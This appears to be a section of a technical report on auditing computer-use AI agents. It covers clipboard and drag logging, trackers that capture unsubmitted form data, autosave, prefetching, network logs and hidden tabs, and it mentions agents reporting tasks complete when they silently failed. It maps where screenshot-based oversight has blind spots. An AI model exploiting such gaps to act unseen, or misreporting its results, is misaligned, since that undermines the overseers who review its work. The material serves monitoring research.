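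Removing secrets automatically is difficult. A harness with access to the DOM can usually recognise a password field, but one that works only from the screen may have just a position and the typed text. Card numbers and one-time codes often go into ordinary fields, where screenshots show them too. Redaction also removes some evidence. If the log records only "secret typed", a reviewer can't tell whether the agent entered the right password or put it in a public comment box by mistake. Recording the field's name and whether the text matched the stored secret would answer both questions without revealing the secret.

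Logs can also identify people without containing any of their text. In a test of MAP, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues tried to identify which of 18 sources (16 people and two agents) had produced a log. They were right 25% of the time using operations, 43% using functions and consequences, and 13% using methods, compared with about 6% by chance. This matters mainly when a recorder also captures a person's input. Keeping only the methods would protect that person better, but MAP has no separate method for an ordinary save, so a Ctrl+S would be recorded only as "edit".

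## Clipboard and drag-and-drop: data that moves without being shown

When an agent types a phone number, the action log contains the digits, but if it pastes the number, the log may contain only "Ctrl+V". The number comes from the clipboard, a temporary store that programs share and that the screen doesn't normally display. One paste can also move far more data than an agent would type.

### From a spreadsheet to a web form

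Suppose the dental clinic has its own agent for office work. A manager asks it to report last month's visits to an insurer by copying them from a spreadsheet into a text box on the insurer's website. The sheet has 60 rows, but only 25 fit on the screen. Its five columns hold the patient's name, the date, the treatment, medical notes and the fee. Someone has hidden the notes column, which the insurer shouldn't receive, and has used red rows to mark patients with unpaid bills.

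| Step | What a screenshot shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Select the range | 25 highlighted rows and four columns | 35 rows and the notes |
| Press Ctrl+C | Perhaps a dashed border around the cells | Everything on the clipboard |
| Switch to the form | An empty box | Everything on the clipboard |
| Press Ctrl+V | The few rows that fit in the box | The other rows, and any data the page read but did not display |

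The copy puts several versions of the same cells on the clipboard. W3C's *Clipboard API and events* (2026), a draft standard for how web pages use the clipboard, gives the example of a spreadsheet range, a single item that the clipboard may hold as a picture, an HTML table, plain text and a custom format such as CSV. The receiving program uses the version that suits it best. A photo editor would take the picture, while a plain text box would take the text. The HTML version can include the colours that show who hasn't paid, but the text version leaves them out.

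Some spreadsheet programs include hidden columns when they copy a range. If an agent uses one to copy a range where hidden column D contains the medical notes of 60 patients, the notes go onto the clipboard, and the only sign of them in the screenshot may be that the column letters skip from C to E. The agent may not have detected the column either. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* describes a similar problem in a 2026 study of agent failures. A web agent called SeeAct repeatedly failed to find a table column that it could have reached by scrolling sideways. SeeAct gave up, but an agent that copied the whole table would have copied the unseen column too.

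The screenshot after the paste can be more useful than the one before it. If the box takes plain text, the notes will probably appear in the rows that fit on the screen, and a reviewer who reads them will spot the mistake. The text may also look garbled. *MagicCopy* (Vaithilingam, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes how tables lose their structure or formatting when people paste them between web pages, spreadsheets and text editors, so a jumbled table in the form doesn't necessarily mean that the agent typed it badly.

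### What a web page can change or read

A web page can intervene in both copying and pasting. When the user copies something, the browser first notifies the page, which can cancel the normal copy and supply its own data. In one of the draft's examples, the page puts "Hello, world!" on the clipboard regardless of what the user selected. Online spreadsheets need this ability to supply their cells in a form that other programs can use. But if the clinic's spreadsheet runs in a browser, a screenshot of highlighted cells is only indirect evidence of what the agent copied.

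The browser also notifies the page before inserting pasted data. The page can then read the HTML version, cancel the normal paste and insert something else. The insurer's page could therefore read all five columns and the red rows but display a neat table with only the four columns the insurer wants, and every screenshot would look correct.

A paste can give data to a page without changing the screen. Under W3C's draft, pasting into a part of the page that doesn't accept text inserts nothing, but the browser still notifies the page. If the agent's click misses the box and the agent presses Ctrl+V anyway, the form stays empty, but a script on the page could read the 60 rows. The data would then have reached the insurer's page in the browser, but not necessarily the insurer's server. Most pages presumably ignore a paste like this.

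Pages can also request the clipboard's contents through a separate interface. Under the draft, only a page with focus can do this, and the browser decides much of the permission policy.

### Shared clipboards and clipboard history

Copied data can leave the computer even if nobody pastes it. Web applications that control a remote computer often keep its clipboard in sync with the local one. According to W3C, the application waits for the local clipboard to change, reads the new contents and sends them to the other device, and this must work without any action by the user. If someone is watching the clinic's agent through such an application, the patient list could reach that person's clipboard as soon as the agent presses Ctrl+C.

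Windows and Apple's systems can also share a clipboard between one person's devices, and Windows can keep a history of copied items. Sharing requires the user to be signed in, so it is more likely on an employee's own computer than on a fresh virtual machine. A history could help an investigator, but it may also keep the patient list available after the agent has copied something else.

### What a drag carries

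Suppose the agent drags a patient's name from the clinic's online schedule into the form. The action log gives the start and end positions, and the screenshots show the name in its new place. But if the name is a link to the patient's record, the drag also carries the address of that record.

WHATWG's *Drag and drop*, part of the HTML standard, lists the data browsers attach to a drag. For selected text, the browser attaches the plain text and the addresses of any links or images in the selection. It also adds any microdata, which is machine-readable information embedded in the page, such as a date or a price. If the agent drags a file from a folder onto a page, the page receives the file's name and full contents.

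The page where the drag starts can add data of its own. In the standard's example, the user drags the word "Apples" and the page attaches the code "fruit-apple". A page can also set the image that follows the pointer, so a screenshot taken during the drag might not show what was moving. Other pages the pointer crosses can detect which formats the drag contains, but only the page where the user drops it can read the data.

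A drag can copy data, move it or create a link to it, and the keys held down may determine which. If the agent moves text out of an editable field, the browser deletes the original. Dragging an email into another folder usually commits a change too. A useful log would therefore include the operation and any keys held.

Clipboard logging alone would miss data moved by drag-and-drop. The Eclectic Light Company's *Copy and paste, drag and drop* (2026) explains that dragging on a Mac works much like copying and pasting but doesn't use the clipboard.

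### How often people move data this way

The best figures come from human users. For *Data Transfer*, Woodruff and Alexander (2019) recorded clipboard and drag-and-drop actions on the Windows computers of 17 people for 90 days, starting in September 2015. Participants used their own machines and usual programs. The table counts every hour in which a participant used the computer at all.

| | Clipboard | Drag-and-drop |
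|---|---|---|
| Actions recorded | 31,567 | 3,432 |
| Average actions per hour | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| Share within one application | 69.5% | 97% |
| Average time taken | 13.7 seconds from copy to first paste | 6.0 seconds |

The clipboard total consists of 12,677 copies, 2,680 cuts and 16,210 pastes. About 92% of the actions involved text and the rest involved files. Roughly three in ten transfers went from one application to another. An auditor would probably care most about these, because moving a paragraph from a report into a web form might expose its contents, which rarely happens when it moves within the report.

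The participants also made 1.6 copies or cuts per hour that they never pasted. Woodruff and Alexander report these as 30% of all clipboard actions, including pastes. Copies and cuts make up only about half of that total, so the share of them that went unused must be closer to 60%. A model that reconstructs a session from video by inferring each copy from a later paste would miss them.

These figures are only a loose guide to office work today. More than half of the participants studied or taught computer science. Some participants averaged over ten clipboard actions an hour, and others fewer than five. Participants could also pause the logger, and the study didn't record when they did.

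### How agents use the clipboard

There seems to be no published count of how often agents copy and paste. The closest studies use categories too broad to separate copying and pasting from other actions. The MAP labelling system, for example, puts Ctrl+C in the same functional class as Ctrl+S.

Newer agents could well use the clipboard more than older ones, because their tasks involve more applications. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 305 tasks that need an average of 3.45 applications each, compared with 1.34 in the original OSWorld. An agent can carry data between applications by retyping it, saving a file or running a script, but the clipboard is often the simplest way.

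Agents that can also run commands can fill the clipboard without copying anything on screen. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to put a 100-line document into a note-taking program. It used a command to load the file onto the clipboard, then clicked in the program and pressed Ctrl+V. This was faster than typing and preserved the text exactly, but there was no selection to see and no Ctrl+C to log. A reviewer would need the command itself to know where the text came from.

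A paste can also go to the wrong place. In an example from *WindowsWorld* (2026), an agent tried to move data from Excel to Word, but the switch to Word failed and it pasted the data back into the spreadsheet. *WindowsWorld* attributes the error to the agent not confirming which window was active. The keystrokes would have been the same if the paste had gone to Word. A screenshot might show the error, unless the pasted cells were out of view or matched what was already there.

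### What a clipboard log would hold

A log of the clinic's transfer could be short:

| Field | At the copy | At the paste |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:14:02 | 10:14:11 |
| Method | Ctrl+C | Ctrl+V |
| Program and window | Spreadsheet, "Visits" | Browser, insurer's form |
| Formats available | Text, HTML, picture | Text, HTML, picture |
| Size | 60 rows, 5 columns | 60 rows, 5 columns |
| Digest of the text | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |

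A reviewer could spot the hidden column from the size alone, since the insurer asked for four columns, and could spot a paste into the wrong program from the window. The digest is a short code computed from the text. If the digests from the copy and the paste match, the clipboard almost certainly held the text the agent had copied when it pasted, and the reviewer can confirm this without reading anyone's medical notes.

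Most of these fields can be recorded in practice. Woodruff and Alexander's logger recorded the time, the method, the type and length of the data, and the source and destination windows, but not the copied text. Vaithilingam and colleagues record the application's name and process number at each copy and paste. Companies may already have some of this information from data-loss-prevention software, which checks for confidential data leaving their computers and can often record or block copying and pasting.

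A logger for agents should watch the clipboard itself as well as keystrokes. Woodruff and Alexander's logger looked for keyboard shortcuts and for clicks on commands such as "Copy", so it would have missed the agent that loaded a file with a command. A logger inside a web page could also miss changes, because under W3C's draft a page without focus is notified of a change only when it regains focus, and the browser may skip changes that newer ones have replaced. A desktop program could instead check the clipboard after every action, and more often while a script is running.

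Drags need separate log entries, which are harder to get right. Woodruff and Alexander's logger initially counted text highlighting and small slips of the mouse while pressing "OK" as drags. An agent's action log has the same problem, because the same mouse movement can select a sentence, adjust a slider or move a file. Recording the object under the pointer at the start and end of the movement would usually distinguish these actions.

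Digests have two weaknesses. First, short or predictable text is easy to guess. A century has about 36,500 possible birth dates, so anyone with the log could compute the digest of each one and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this, as long as the key is stored away from the log. Second, a tiny difference in the text produces a completely different digest. Browsers on Windows, for instance, may change the line-ending characters when a page writes text to the clipboard. A mismatch therefore justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the agent altered anything.

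The log also can't show what the insurer's page did with the data. It lists the formats available at the time of the paste but may not record which one the page used. If the harness can read the DOM, it can save the full contents of the box after the paste, including the rows that don't fit on the screen. This would show what the form contained, but not what a script had read and kept elsewhere.

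## Web pages that send or save data before anyone presses submit

A script on a web page can send a form's contents to a server before anyone clicks "Submit". Suppose the patient's agent enters a name, a birth date and a phone number on the dental clinic's booking page, finds that the 2:30 slot is taken, and leaves. The screenshots show a half-completed form and then a different page, so a reviewer would probably conclude that nobody received the data. The reviewer would be right on most sites, but on some a script would already have sent the data.

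### Leaky Forms

To measure how common this is, Senol, Acar and colleagues (2022), in *Leaky Forms*, sent an automated browser to 100,000 popular websites in May and June 2021, once from Frankfurt and once from New York. On each site it behaved much like an agent that gives up halfway:

1. It looked for an email or password field on the home page. If it found none, it followed up to ten links, starting with those that mentioned signing in or registering.
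2. It typed an email address unique to that site, with random pauses between keys, and pressed Tab to leave the field.
3. It moved on without submitting the form.

The researchers then searched the recorded traffic for the address. Trackers often encode the address or send a hash of it, a digest like the ones in a clipboard log, so the researchers computed many encodings and hashes of each address, combined up to three layers deep, and looked for them in URLs, cookies and request bodies. The browser also saved screenshots, but Senol and colleagues mention them only as a debugging aid.

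| Who received the typed address or its hash | Sites, EU visits | Sites, US visits |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, including the site's own servers | 4,395 | 5,518 |
| An outside domain | 2,633 | 3,790 |
| An outside tracker | 1,844 | 2,950 |

When the browser visited from the EU, trackers received the address on 3.0% of the sites where it could fill in a field. From the US, the share was 4.8%. Including the sites' own servers raises the shares to about 7% and 9%. The researchers focus on trackers because a site can have a good reason to send an address early, such as checking whether a username is free. An auditor may still care about data sent to the site's own servers, for example if the patient didn't want the clinic to have a phone number until the booking was certain.

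The rate depends on the type of site. On visits from the US, trackers received the address on 19.0% of fashion and beauty sites but only 0.7% of government and military ones. Refusing cookies made little difference. Among sites whose consent dialog the browser could recognise, rejecting everything cut the number of leaking sites from 228 to 199 on visits from the US and from 202 to 201 on visits from the EU.

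Some trackers sent the address one character at a time. If an agent typed the wrong person's address and deleted it before the next screenshot, these trackers could have received both the mistake and the correction.

Trackers also collected passwords on 52 sites. Nearly all of these cases came from a Yandex tool that records visits so site owners can replay them. Senol and colleagues consider the collection accidental. They reported it, and Yandex released a fix. In the six weeks after the desktop visits, 88 sites sent a total of 290 emails to addresses that the browser had typed but never submitted.

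### Leaving the page, and later studies

Whether a page sends what an agent has typed can depend on how the agent leaves the form. In the main measurement, Facebook received addresses on only 21 sites visited from the EU. In March 2022, the researchers repeated the test with the browser clicking something that led away from the page. They estimated that 7,379 sites may leak addresses to Meta, Facebook's owner, when visited from the EU, and 8,438 when visited from the US, according to IFLScience. Meta's documentation described collection when a user clicks "Submit", but Gunes Acar told Fortune (2022) that the code responded to a click on any button or link. Changes to the sites between the two tests could explain some of the increase, but it is far too large for that to be the main explanation.

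The behaviour seems to have continued. Kieserman, Andreou and colleagues (2025), in *Tracker Installations Are Not Created Equal*, confirmed that Meta's tracker may collect form data after clicks on unrelated buttons. They found the tracker on 28.2% of 40,150 sites, and 62.3% of those installations were set to collect form data, which is roughly one site in six overall. Among health sites with the tracker, the share was lower, at 30.8%. These figures describe settings, not observed transmissions. Most sites that had turned collection on had set it to include names and phone numbers, which the clinic's form also asks for.

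In *Every Keystroke You Make*, Munir, Demir and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on 15,000 sites, again without submitting any forms. On 3.18% of them, an outside script captured keystrokes and sent them to another company's server. On 14.5%, outside companies collected form contents by other means, most often by reading the fields directly. The second figure covers any text in any form, including search boxes, so it isn't directly comparable to the much lower 2021 results. A search box that suggests results has to send each partial query to a server, and few people would object to that.

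None of these studies used a computer-use agent, so the rates are only a guide to what agents disclose. The risk also grows with the number of sites. If each site has a chance p of sending typed data to a tracker, and the sites are independent, an agent that starts a form on n sites reaches at least one tracker with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a patient asks an agent to compare prices at 20 clinics, each of which wants an email address before it shows a quote. If the agent types the address into all 20 forms, the 2021 rates imply a 46% chance that at least one site sends it before the agent presses submit when browsing from the EU, and a 63% chance from the US. Clinics may well differ from the average site, but if the agent submits only one form, a reviewer shouldn't assume that the other 19 disclosed nothing.

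An agent that asks for permission just before clicking "Confirm" has already typed everything. If the patient refuses, the booking doesn't go through, but the page may already have disclosed their data. OpenAI's rule that typing sensitive data counts as transmission addresses this, provided the harness asks for permission before the typing starts.

### Autosave

Many web editors and some forms save changes without a save button. A page might send its contents to the server when the user leaves a field, or after two seconds without a keystroke. Typing is then a committing step, and so is ticking a box on a settings page that applies each change immediately. Abrich's estimate of one to three commits per workflow would be much too low for such software.

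Agents may trigger more of these saves than people do, because they often pause for several seconds between actions. On a page that saves after two seconds, nearly every pause stores whatever the form holds. Suppose the clinic's office agent types a new phone number into the wrong patient's record, notices the mistake in the next screenshot and restores the old number. The page saves both changes. The final record is correct, but the clinic's system held the wrong number for a few seconds, and an automatic appointment reminder could have gone to it.

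Autosave matters most when other people or programs use the data as soon as it changes, as with a shared document, a price list or a patient record. It is usually harmless when the page saves a private draft that only the user can open. Some pages keep drafts only in the browser, in which case nothing reaches a server at all. These cases can look identical in a screenshot, and even a small "Saved" label may not indicate where the data went. (A server can also delay or refuse a save, which comes up under "Confirmation pages and what the server stored".)

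### Prefetching

A browser may request a page that nobody has opened, so that the page appears faster if someone does open it. MDN's *Speculation Rules API*, a reference guide for web developers, describes two ways of doing this. In prefetching, the browser downloads the page but doesn't run its scripts. In prerendering, it loads the whole page in an invisible tab and runs the scripts. Not every major browser supports the feature.

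Under WHATWG's HTML standard, a site can ask the browser to load a page early at even a slight hint of interest, such as a pointer moving towards a link. Browsers may also load pages early while someone types in the address bar. Chrome prerenders an address when its confidence level is above 50%, according to Chrome for Developers' *Prerender pages in Chrome for instant page navigations*. An agent whose pointer jumps straight to its target may trigger fewer early loads than a person moving a mouse.

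Most of these requests are harmless, but some sites change something whenever a browser requests a certain address. MDN warns developers about addresses that sign the user out, add an item to a shopping cart, send a one-time code by text message or use up a monthly allowance of free articles. If an agent's session ends for no visible reason, or the patient receives a code that nobody asked for, a prefetched page may be the cause.

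The more common problem for a reviewer is probably a false accusation. If a list of patients prefetches the records it links to, the traffic could include a record that the agent never opened. The download may matter under a strict privacy rule, but it isn't evidence that the agent read the record. Browsers mark such requests with a header called "Sec-Purpose", so a reviewer can filter them out. *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2025) announced a plan to add this header to Chrome's prefetches. Older ones may carry only a similar header called "Purpose", so a filter should look for both.

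Prefetching can also make a screenshot show outdated information. In one of MDN's examples, the browser prerenders an empty shopping cart, the user adds an item, and the cart page still appears empty when the user opens it. An agent that trusted this page might add the item again.

### Background refreshes

Pages also request new data after they have loaded. The clinic's booking page might request the list of free slots from the server every ten seconds, and a mail page might check for new messages. MDN recommends this sort of refresh when a page's contents can become out of date with the server's data.

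Nearly all of this traffic is irrelevant to a reviewer, but it can show what the page had received by the time of a click. If a reply at 10:02:30 listed the 2:30 slot as taken and the agent clicked that slot at 10:02:38, either the page failed to show that it was taken or the agent overlooked it. A refresh can also affect the site itself, such as by keeping a session signed in or extending a temporary hold on a slot.

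### What a network log records

A network log records the requests a program sent and the replies it received. Browser automation tools can export one in a standard format called HAR. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* lists what the log contains, including the address and method of each request, the reply code, the timing and the contents of the reply. The method is usually GET, which asks for something, or POST, which sends something. A reply code in the 200s normally means the server accepted the request, and 404 means it found nothing at that address. The log can also hold the data sent with a request, which is called the body.

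An invented log of the abandoned booking might look like this:

| Time | Request | Data sent | Reply | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | GET clinic.example/book | None | 200 | The agent opens the form |
| 10:02:19 | POST clinic.example/draft | Name, birth date | 200 | Autosave |
| 10:02:27 | POST stats.example/collect | Hash of the phone number | 204 | A tracker |
| 10:02:30 | GET clinic.example/slots | None | 200 | Background refresh; 2:30 is now taken |
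| 10:02:34 | GET clinic.example/prices | None | 200 | Prefetch, marked "Sec-Purpose" |
| 10:02:41 | GET clinic.example/home | None | 200 | The agent leaves |

The log contains no request that submits the booking, which agrees with the screenshots. But it shows that the clinic has the patient's name and birth date, and that another company has a hash of the phone number. A reviewer could confirm the hash by computing it from the number. The request addresses are also useful because two forms that look the same can send their data to different places (see "Clicks based on an outdated screenshot").

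The last column is an interpretation, because a request log doesn't normally record whether a click, a timer or a script triggered a request. A reviewer also needs the action log to determine this, and the two logs' clocks must be synchronized.

### WebArena Verified

Researchers already use network logs to score agents. WebArena is a benchmark with 812 tasks on private copies of shopping sites, forums and other web applications. According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), it scored a run by checking the agent's answer, the final address or the contents of the resulting page. A revised version, *WebArena Verified*, replaces many of these checks with checks on network traffic.

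ServiceNow, the software company behind the revision, gives the example of a sales report for February 2023. The scoring program looks for a request to the report's address with the right start and end dates, and ignores values that vary between visits, such as a session number. It can also check the contents of a submitted form, the response's status code and the page the request came from. For a booking task, a similar check could require a submission with Tuesday and 2:30 in the body. Because the program works from a saved log, it can rescore an old run without repeating it, which would also be useful to an auditor.

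The revision cut false negatives (correct runs scored as failures) by about 11% for the one baseline agent reported. That drop can't be attributed to the network checks alone, because the revision also clarified ambiguous instructions, repaired faulty checks and replaced loose text matching. ServiceNow's main argument for the network checks is that they keep working when a site's layout changes.

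The checks look for one particular request from the browser, but an agent may be able to complete the same task another way. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* had to assemble different checks to compare a browser agent fairly with one that calls a site's programming interface directly. Auditors face the same problem, because when an expected request is missing from a log, the agent may have done nothing or may have used another method.

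The paper's abstract also describes verifying "backend state" for tasks that change something, but the evaluator ServiceNow documents checks requests and replies without querying the database.

### Where a network log falls short

A browser can record its own traffic in readable form because it does the encryption itself. Other programs encrypt theirs separately. If the agent sends an email from a desktop mail program, a network recorder may capture only the server, the time and the amount of data. Companies can route traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, but some programs won't connect through one.

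Even within the browser, a simple recorder can miss some of the data a page sends. Senol and colleagues had to extend theirs to capture WebSockets, connections that stay open so a page and a server can exchange messages at any time. The email address was sent this way on 67 sites in the EU and 132 in the US. Trackers can also disguise the data. Senol and colleagues discovered two unfamiliar encodings only because companies emailed addresses that the researchers' search of the traffic had missed. Munir and colleagues received unsolicited marketing email linked to 50 sites but could identify keystroke capture on only three of them. So if the patient's phone number doesn't appear in a log, that is decent evidence that nobody sent it in plain form, but weaker evidence that nobody sent it at all. The log also can't show what a company does with the data it receives.

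A log of every request can also become very large. A single page can make a hundred requests for images, fonts and scripts, and a refresh every ten seconds adds 360 an hour. Keeping only POST requests would make the log much smaller, but it would lose any data that a tracker puts in the address of a GET request. A better compromise is to keep the time, address, method and reply code of every request, and the bodies only of requests that send data. The harness already has the values that the agent typed, so it can also search all the traffic for them.

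Request bodies contain the information that people want to protect. Even if the harness keeps the clinic password out of the action log, the browser still has to send it, so it appears in the body of the sign-in request. Cookies in the request log can be just as sensitive, because someone who copies one may be able to use the account without a password. A developer should remove passwords and cookies before storing the log, and replace other private values with keyed digests. The search for typed values has to run before these changes, because it can't match values that have been removed or replaced.

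A successful reply code doesn't prove that the agent made the right booking. A server can return 200 with a page that reads "Sorry, this time is no longer available", or after saving a booking for the wrong day because the agent chose that day. The request body would show the wrong day, and the reply might include a booking number, so the log of requests and replies is considerably better evidence than a thank-you page, though it still doesn't prove what the database holds.

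## Other tabs, background windows and the rest of the page

A screenshot shows only one browser tab, and often only part of it, while a network log can cover every tab. This matters little when the whole task happens on one page, as in the patient's booking, but it matters more in office work, where an agent may look up a fact in one system, enter it in another and file the result in a third.

### HealthAdminBench

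*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind of work, based on more than 100 hours of observing administrative tasks. Its 135 tasks run on four imitation websites: a patient record system, two insurers' portals and a fax tool. In one of the harder tasks, the agent requests approval for a treatment through an insurer's portal, then notes the authorisation in the patient's record. A task counts as complete only if every part of it is right.

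The benchmark defines a session's state as everything in all the browser sessions, but the agent sees only the current viewport or a structured list of page elements. A final screenshot of a note in the patient's record doesn't show whether the portal accepted the request. Even a screenshot of the portal may not show this. *CHI-Bench* (2026), another healthcare benchmark, notes that the fields with the insurer's decision appear only after the agent navigates to them.

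Bedi and colleagues' breakdown implies that 61 of the 135 tasks, or 45%, involve moving a document between systems, for example by downloading a clinical note and attaching it to a request. A single tab can't show both ends of the transfer. The share in ordinary office work could be quite different, because the benchmark deliberately includes tasks that cross systems.

Hidden tabs also make it harder to judge what an agent entered. Bedi and colleagues read through Claude Opus 4.6's runs and found that it often failed to write down details it would need later in another system. A reviewer may see a plausible diagnosis code on the insurer's form but needs the patient's record to check whether it is the right one.

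### Rechecking one tab or several

Abrich tested two ways of checking an agent's work on these tasks. One reloads a single tab to see whether the expected result is there. The other adds a ledger in which the software tracks the task's identifiers, amounts and dates from tab to tab. When a check fails, the system stops and asks a person instead of reporting success. Abrich compared each method with an unchecked agent, using 24 runs per group.

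| Out of 24 runs | Unchecked, reload test | One tab reloaded | Unchecked, ledger test | Ledger across tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 17 (70.8%) | 11 (45.8%) | 14 (58.3%) | 10 (41.7%) |
| Correct and reported complete | 7 (29.2%) | 5 (20.8%) | 10 (41.7%) | 11 (45.8%) |
| Stopped for a person | 0 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| False alarms among these | – | 5 | – | 1 |

Reloading one tab reduced silent errors (p = 0.031) but also stopped five correct runs. All five involved several tabs, so the evidence of success was probably in a tab that the software had not reloaded.

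Abrich credits the ledger with raising verified completions by 25 percentage points over the single-tab reload. That comparison overstates the ledger's benefit, because the unchecked agent also did better in the ledger test, with ten correct runs compared with seven in the reload test. Compared with the unchecked agent in the same test, reloading produced two fewer verified completions and the ledger produced one more. Silent errors fell by six with reloading and by four with the ledger. The ledger's clearest advantage is in false alarms, but there were only six in total, so chance could explain the difference.

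Ten silent errors remained even with the ledger. Some of these probably had nothing to do with hidden tabs, since an agent can also misread a rule or choose the wrong treatment code when the information it needs is on screen.

### What one frame can establish

Abrich also gives a formal version of the problem. Let Y be 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, let S be the state of the visible pane, and let O be a screenshot of it. If the fact that decides Y is outside the pane, then

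I(Y; O | S) = 0

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much the screenshot reduces uncertainty about the outcome for someone who already knows what the pane shows.

Suppose the clinic's office agent has written an email to an insurer, and the mail program now shows the inbox. The email is either in the "Sent" folder (Y = 1) or still in "Drafts" (Y = 0), and the inbox looks the same in both cases. The reviewer knows from past sessions that the agent sends such emails 80% of the time.

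The program draws the same pane either way, so any particular screenshot o is equally likely in both cases. As with a Ctrl+S that leaves no visible trace, Bayes' rule then leaves the reviewer's estimate unchanged:

P(Y = 1 | o, S) = P(Y = 1 | S) = 0.8

Mutual information is the average of log[P(Y | O, S) / P(Y | S)]. That ratio is always 1 here, so its logarithm and the average are both 0.

The same limit applies to any program that judges the outcome from this screenshot alone:

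P(pass, Y = 0 | S) = P(pass | S) × P(Y = 0 | S)

If the program passes 100 such runs, about 20 of them will be runs in which the agent never sent the message. If it passes only 50, about ten of those passes will be wrong, which is still one in five. The program can be sure of avoiding wrong passes only if it passes none of these runs.

Abrich assumes that, given the visible pane, the screenshot is independent of the outcome, and the proof needs few steps beyond that assumption. The result is correct but easy to overinterpret.

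The visible pane can itself be good evidence. Many mail programs show a count beside "Drafts". Suppose the count appears in 90% of cases where the agent has not sent the message, and in 10% of cases where it has, because another draft remains. If there is no count, the chance that the agent sent the message rises from 80% to about 97%. If there is one, the chance falls to about 31%. Abrich's result only means that studying the pixels further won't help once the reviewer has factored in the count. If a pane appears only after a successful send, one screenshot of it is enough to show that the message was sent.

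The result also covers only one frame, whereas a screenshot record usually has many. If the agent opened "Sent" after sending the message, we may be able to answer the question from that frame. We couldn't answer it from a frame that shows the folder before the message was sent, so the order of the frames matters.

Abrich tested a small version of this by training an image model on the first and last frames of desktop sessions. On 160 runs in four programs that were not in the training data, its AUROC was 0.79, up from 0.63 before. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Abrich attributes about 45% of the failures to files, mail folders and settings that the pixels did not show. ("The same runs judged from screenshots and from the machine's state" also covers hidden file changes.) That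 share would probably be lower for a reviewer with the full record, because the agent may have opened the right folder partway through the session. A small model can also miss a visible error.

### How state leaves the frame

A fact that the screenshot doesn't show can be in another tab, in a background window or elsewhere on the page, and these cases need different remedies. The examples follow the clinic's office agent as it requests approval for a dental crown.

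| Where the state is | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Below the visible part of a page | A warning that the patient's policy has lapsed | Scrolling, or a full-page capture |
| In a collapsed section | The reason for a refusal, under "Details" | Opening the section, or often the DOM |
| In an inactive tab | The insurer's form, still waiting for a signature | Switching to the tab |
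| In a covered window | A dialog asking whether to replace a file | A list of windows, or a capture of that one |
| In a background process | An X-ray that is still uploading | The program's own status or log |
| In a separate session | An agent working on a virtual display | A recording of that display |

Text further down the page is probably the most common kind of hidden content and the easiest to deal with. Inactive tabs are harder because their contents may be out of date. An insurer's portal might still show "Pending" ten minutes after the insurer approved a dental crown, because nobody has reloaded the page. A screenshot taken after switching back to that tab would show the earlier status.

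A page can also have its own tabs, such as "Coverage" and "Notes" in a patient record, which the browser doesn't list as open tabs. Abrich's software looks for required tabs through accessibility roles, the labels that tell screen readers what each part of a page is for.

Some outcomes may not appear on any screen the agent can open. Abrich gives three examples: a change that reaches the server after the agent has read the page, a change by another worker on the same job, and a record that no list or search displays. Detecting them requires the methods in "Checking the stored record after each committing step".

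### Agents that work in the background

Many agents now share a computer with the person they work for. OpenAI suggests using Codex, its coding agent, for tasks that run in the background on a Mac while the user works elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude works in background windows by default on macOS 15 or later. Android Authority reported the feature in early September in *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (2026). Google added computer use to its Gemini app for Mac in November, as Friedman announced in *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (2026).

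An agent can operate a program without bringing it to the front. *Inside macOS window internals* (Bonacci, 2026) describes an open-source driver that does this on a Mac without moving the user's pointer or changing which window has focus. Someone at the computer could therefore watch the screen throughout and see no sign of a click.

What the user sees depends on the product and its settings:

- **Claude in Cowork:** On a recent Mac, the user's own work stays on the screen. Claude asks for permission the first time in each session that it needs the full screen. Users who would rather watch can choose a setting called "Full control".
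- **Claude Code:** Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes a version that takes over the screen and hides other programs. The user can still see the terminal window, but the harness leaves it out of the screenshots. Notifications appear when Claude starts and finishes.
- **Codex on a locked Mac:** If the user has enabled this, Codex can temporarily unlock the computer while covering every display. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) describes a cover with the words "Codex is Using Your Mac". Any local keyboard or pointer input locks the computer again.
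- **Codex on Windows:** In June, *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026) reported that the agent takes over the active desktop, so the user can watch it but can't do other work on the machine.
- **Hermes:** According to Nous Research's documentation, this agent can run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own display. Its work then doesn't appear on the user's screen at all, unless the user opens a view of that display.

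An employer's ordinary screen recorder can't replace the agent's screenshots, because it would capture the windows in front of the employee, while the agent's harness may capture only the window the agent is using. Suppose a receptionist corrects a patient's phone number in one window while the agent has the same record open in another. If the agent then saves its older copy, it may undo the correction, even though neither recording shows a mistake.

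*Computer-Use 2.0* (Bonacci, DuPont and Wendt, 2026) describes agents working in separate windows on one machine, each with its own pointer and recording. A reviewer would need all the recordings, with synchronized clocks, to see how the agents' work overlapped.

The website's records may not show whether the agent or the user made a change either. OpenAI warns that sites may treat an agent's clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's account. In that case, the harness's action log is the best way to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

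An agent can also cause something to happen in a program it isn't allowed to see. Anthropic gives the example of a link in an email program that opens in Chrome even though the user hasn't given Claude access to Chrome. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from Claude but can't stop the link from opening, so the screenshots might show a click with no apparent effect. If the linked page confirms an appointment as soon as it loads, that click was a committing step.

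### Tab and window inventories

An inventory is a list of the open tabs and windows, which the harness can save after each action. For the crown request, one entry might look like this:

| Tab or window | Opened | Last in front | Address or view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient record | 14:02 | Now | records.example/patient/118 |
| Insurer's portal | 14:05 | 14:11 | insurer.example/request/new |
| Fax tool | 14:05 | Never | fax.example/home |
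| Mail program | 13:40 | 14:03 | Inbox |

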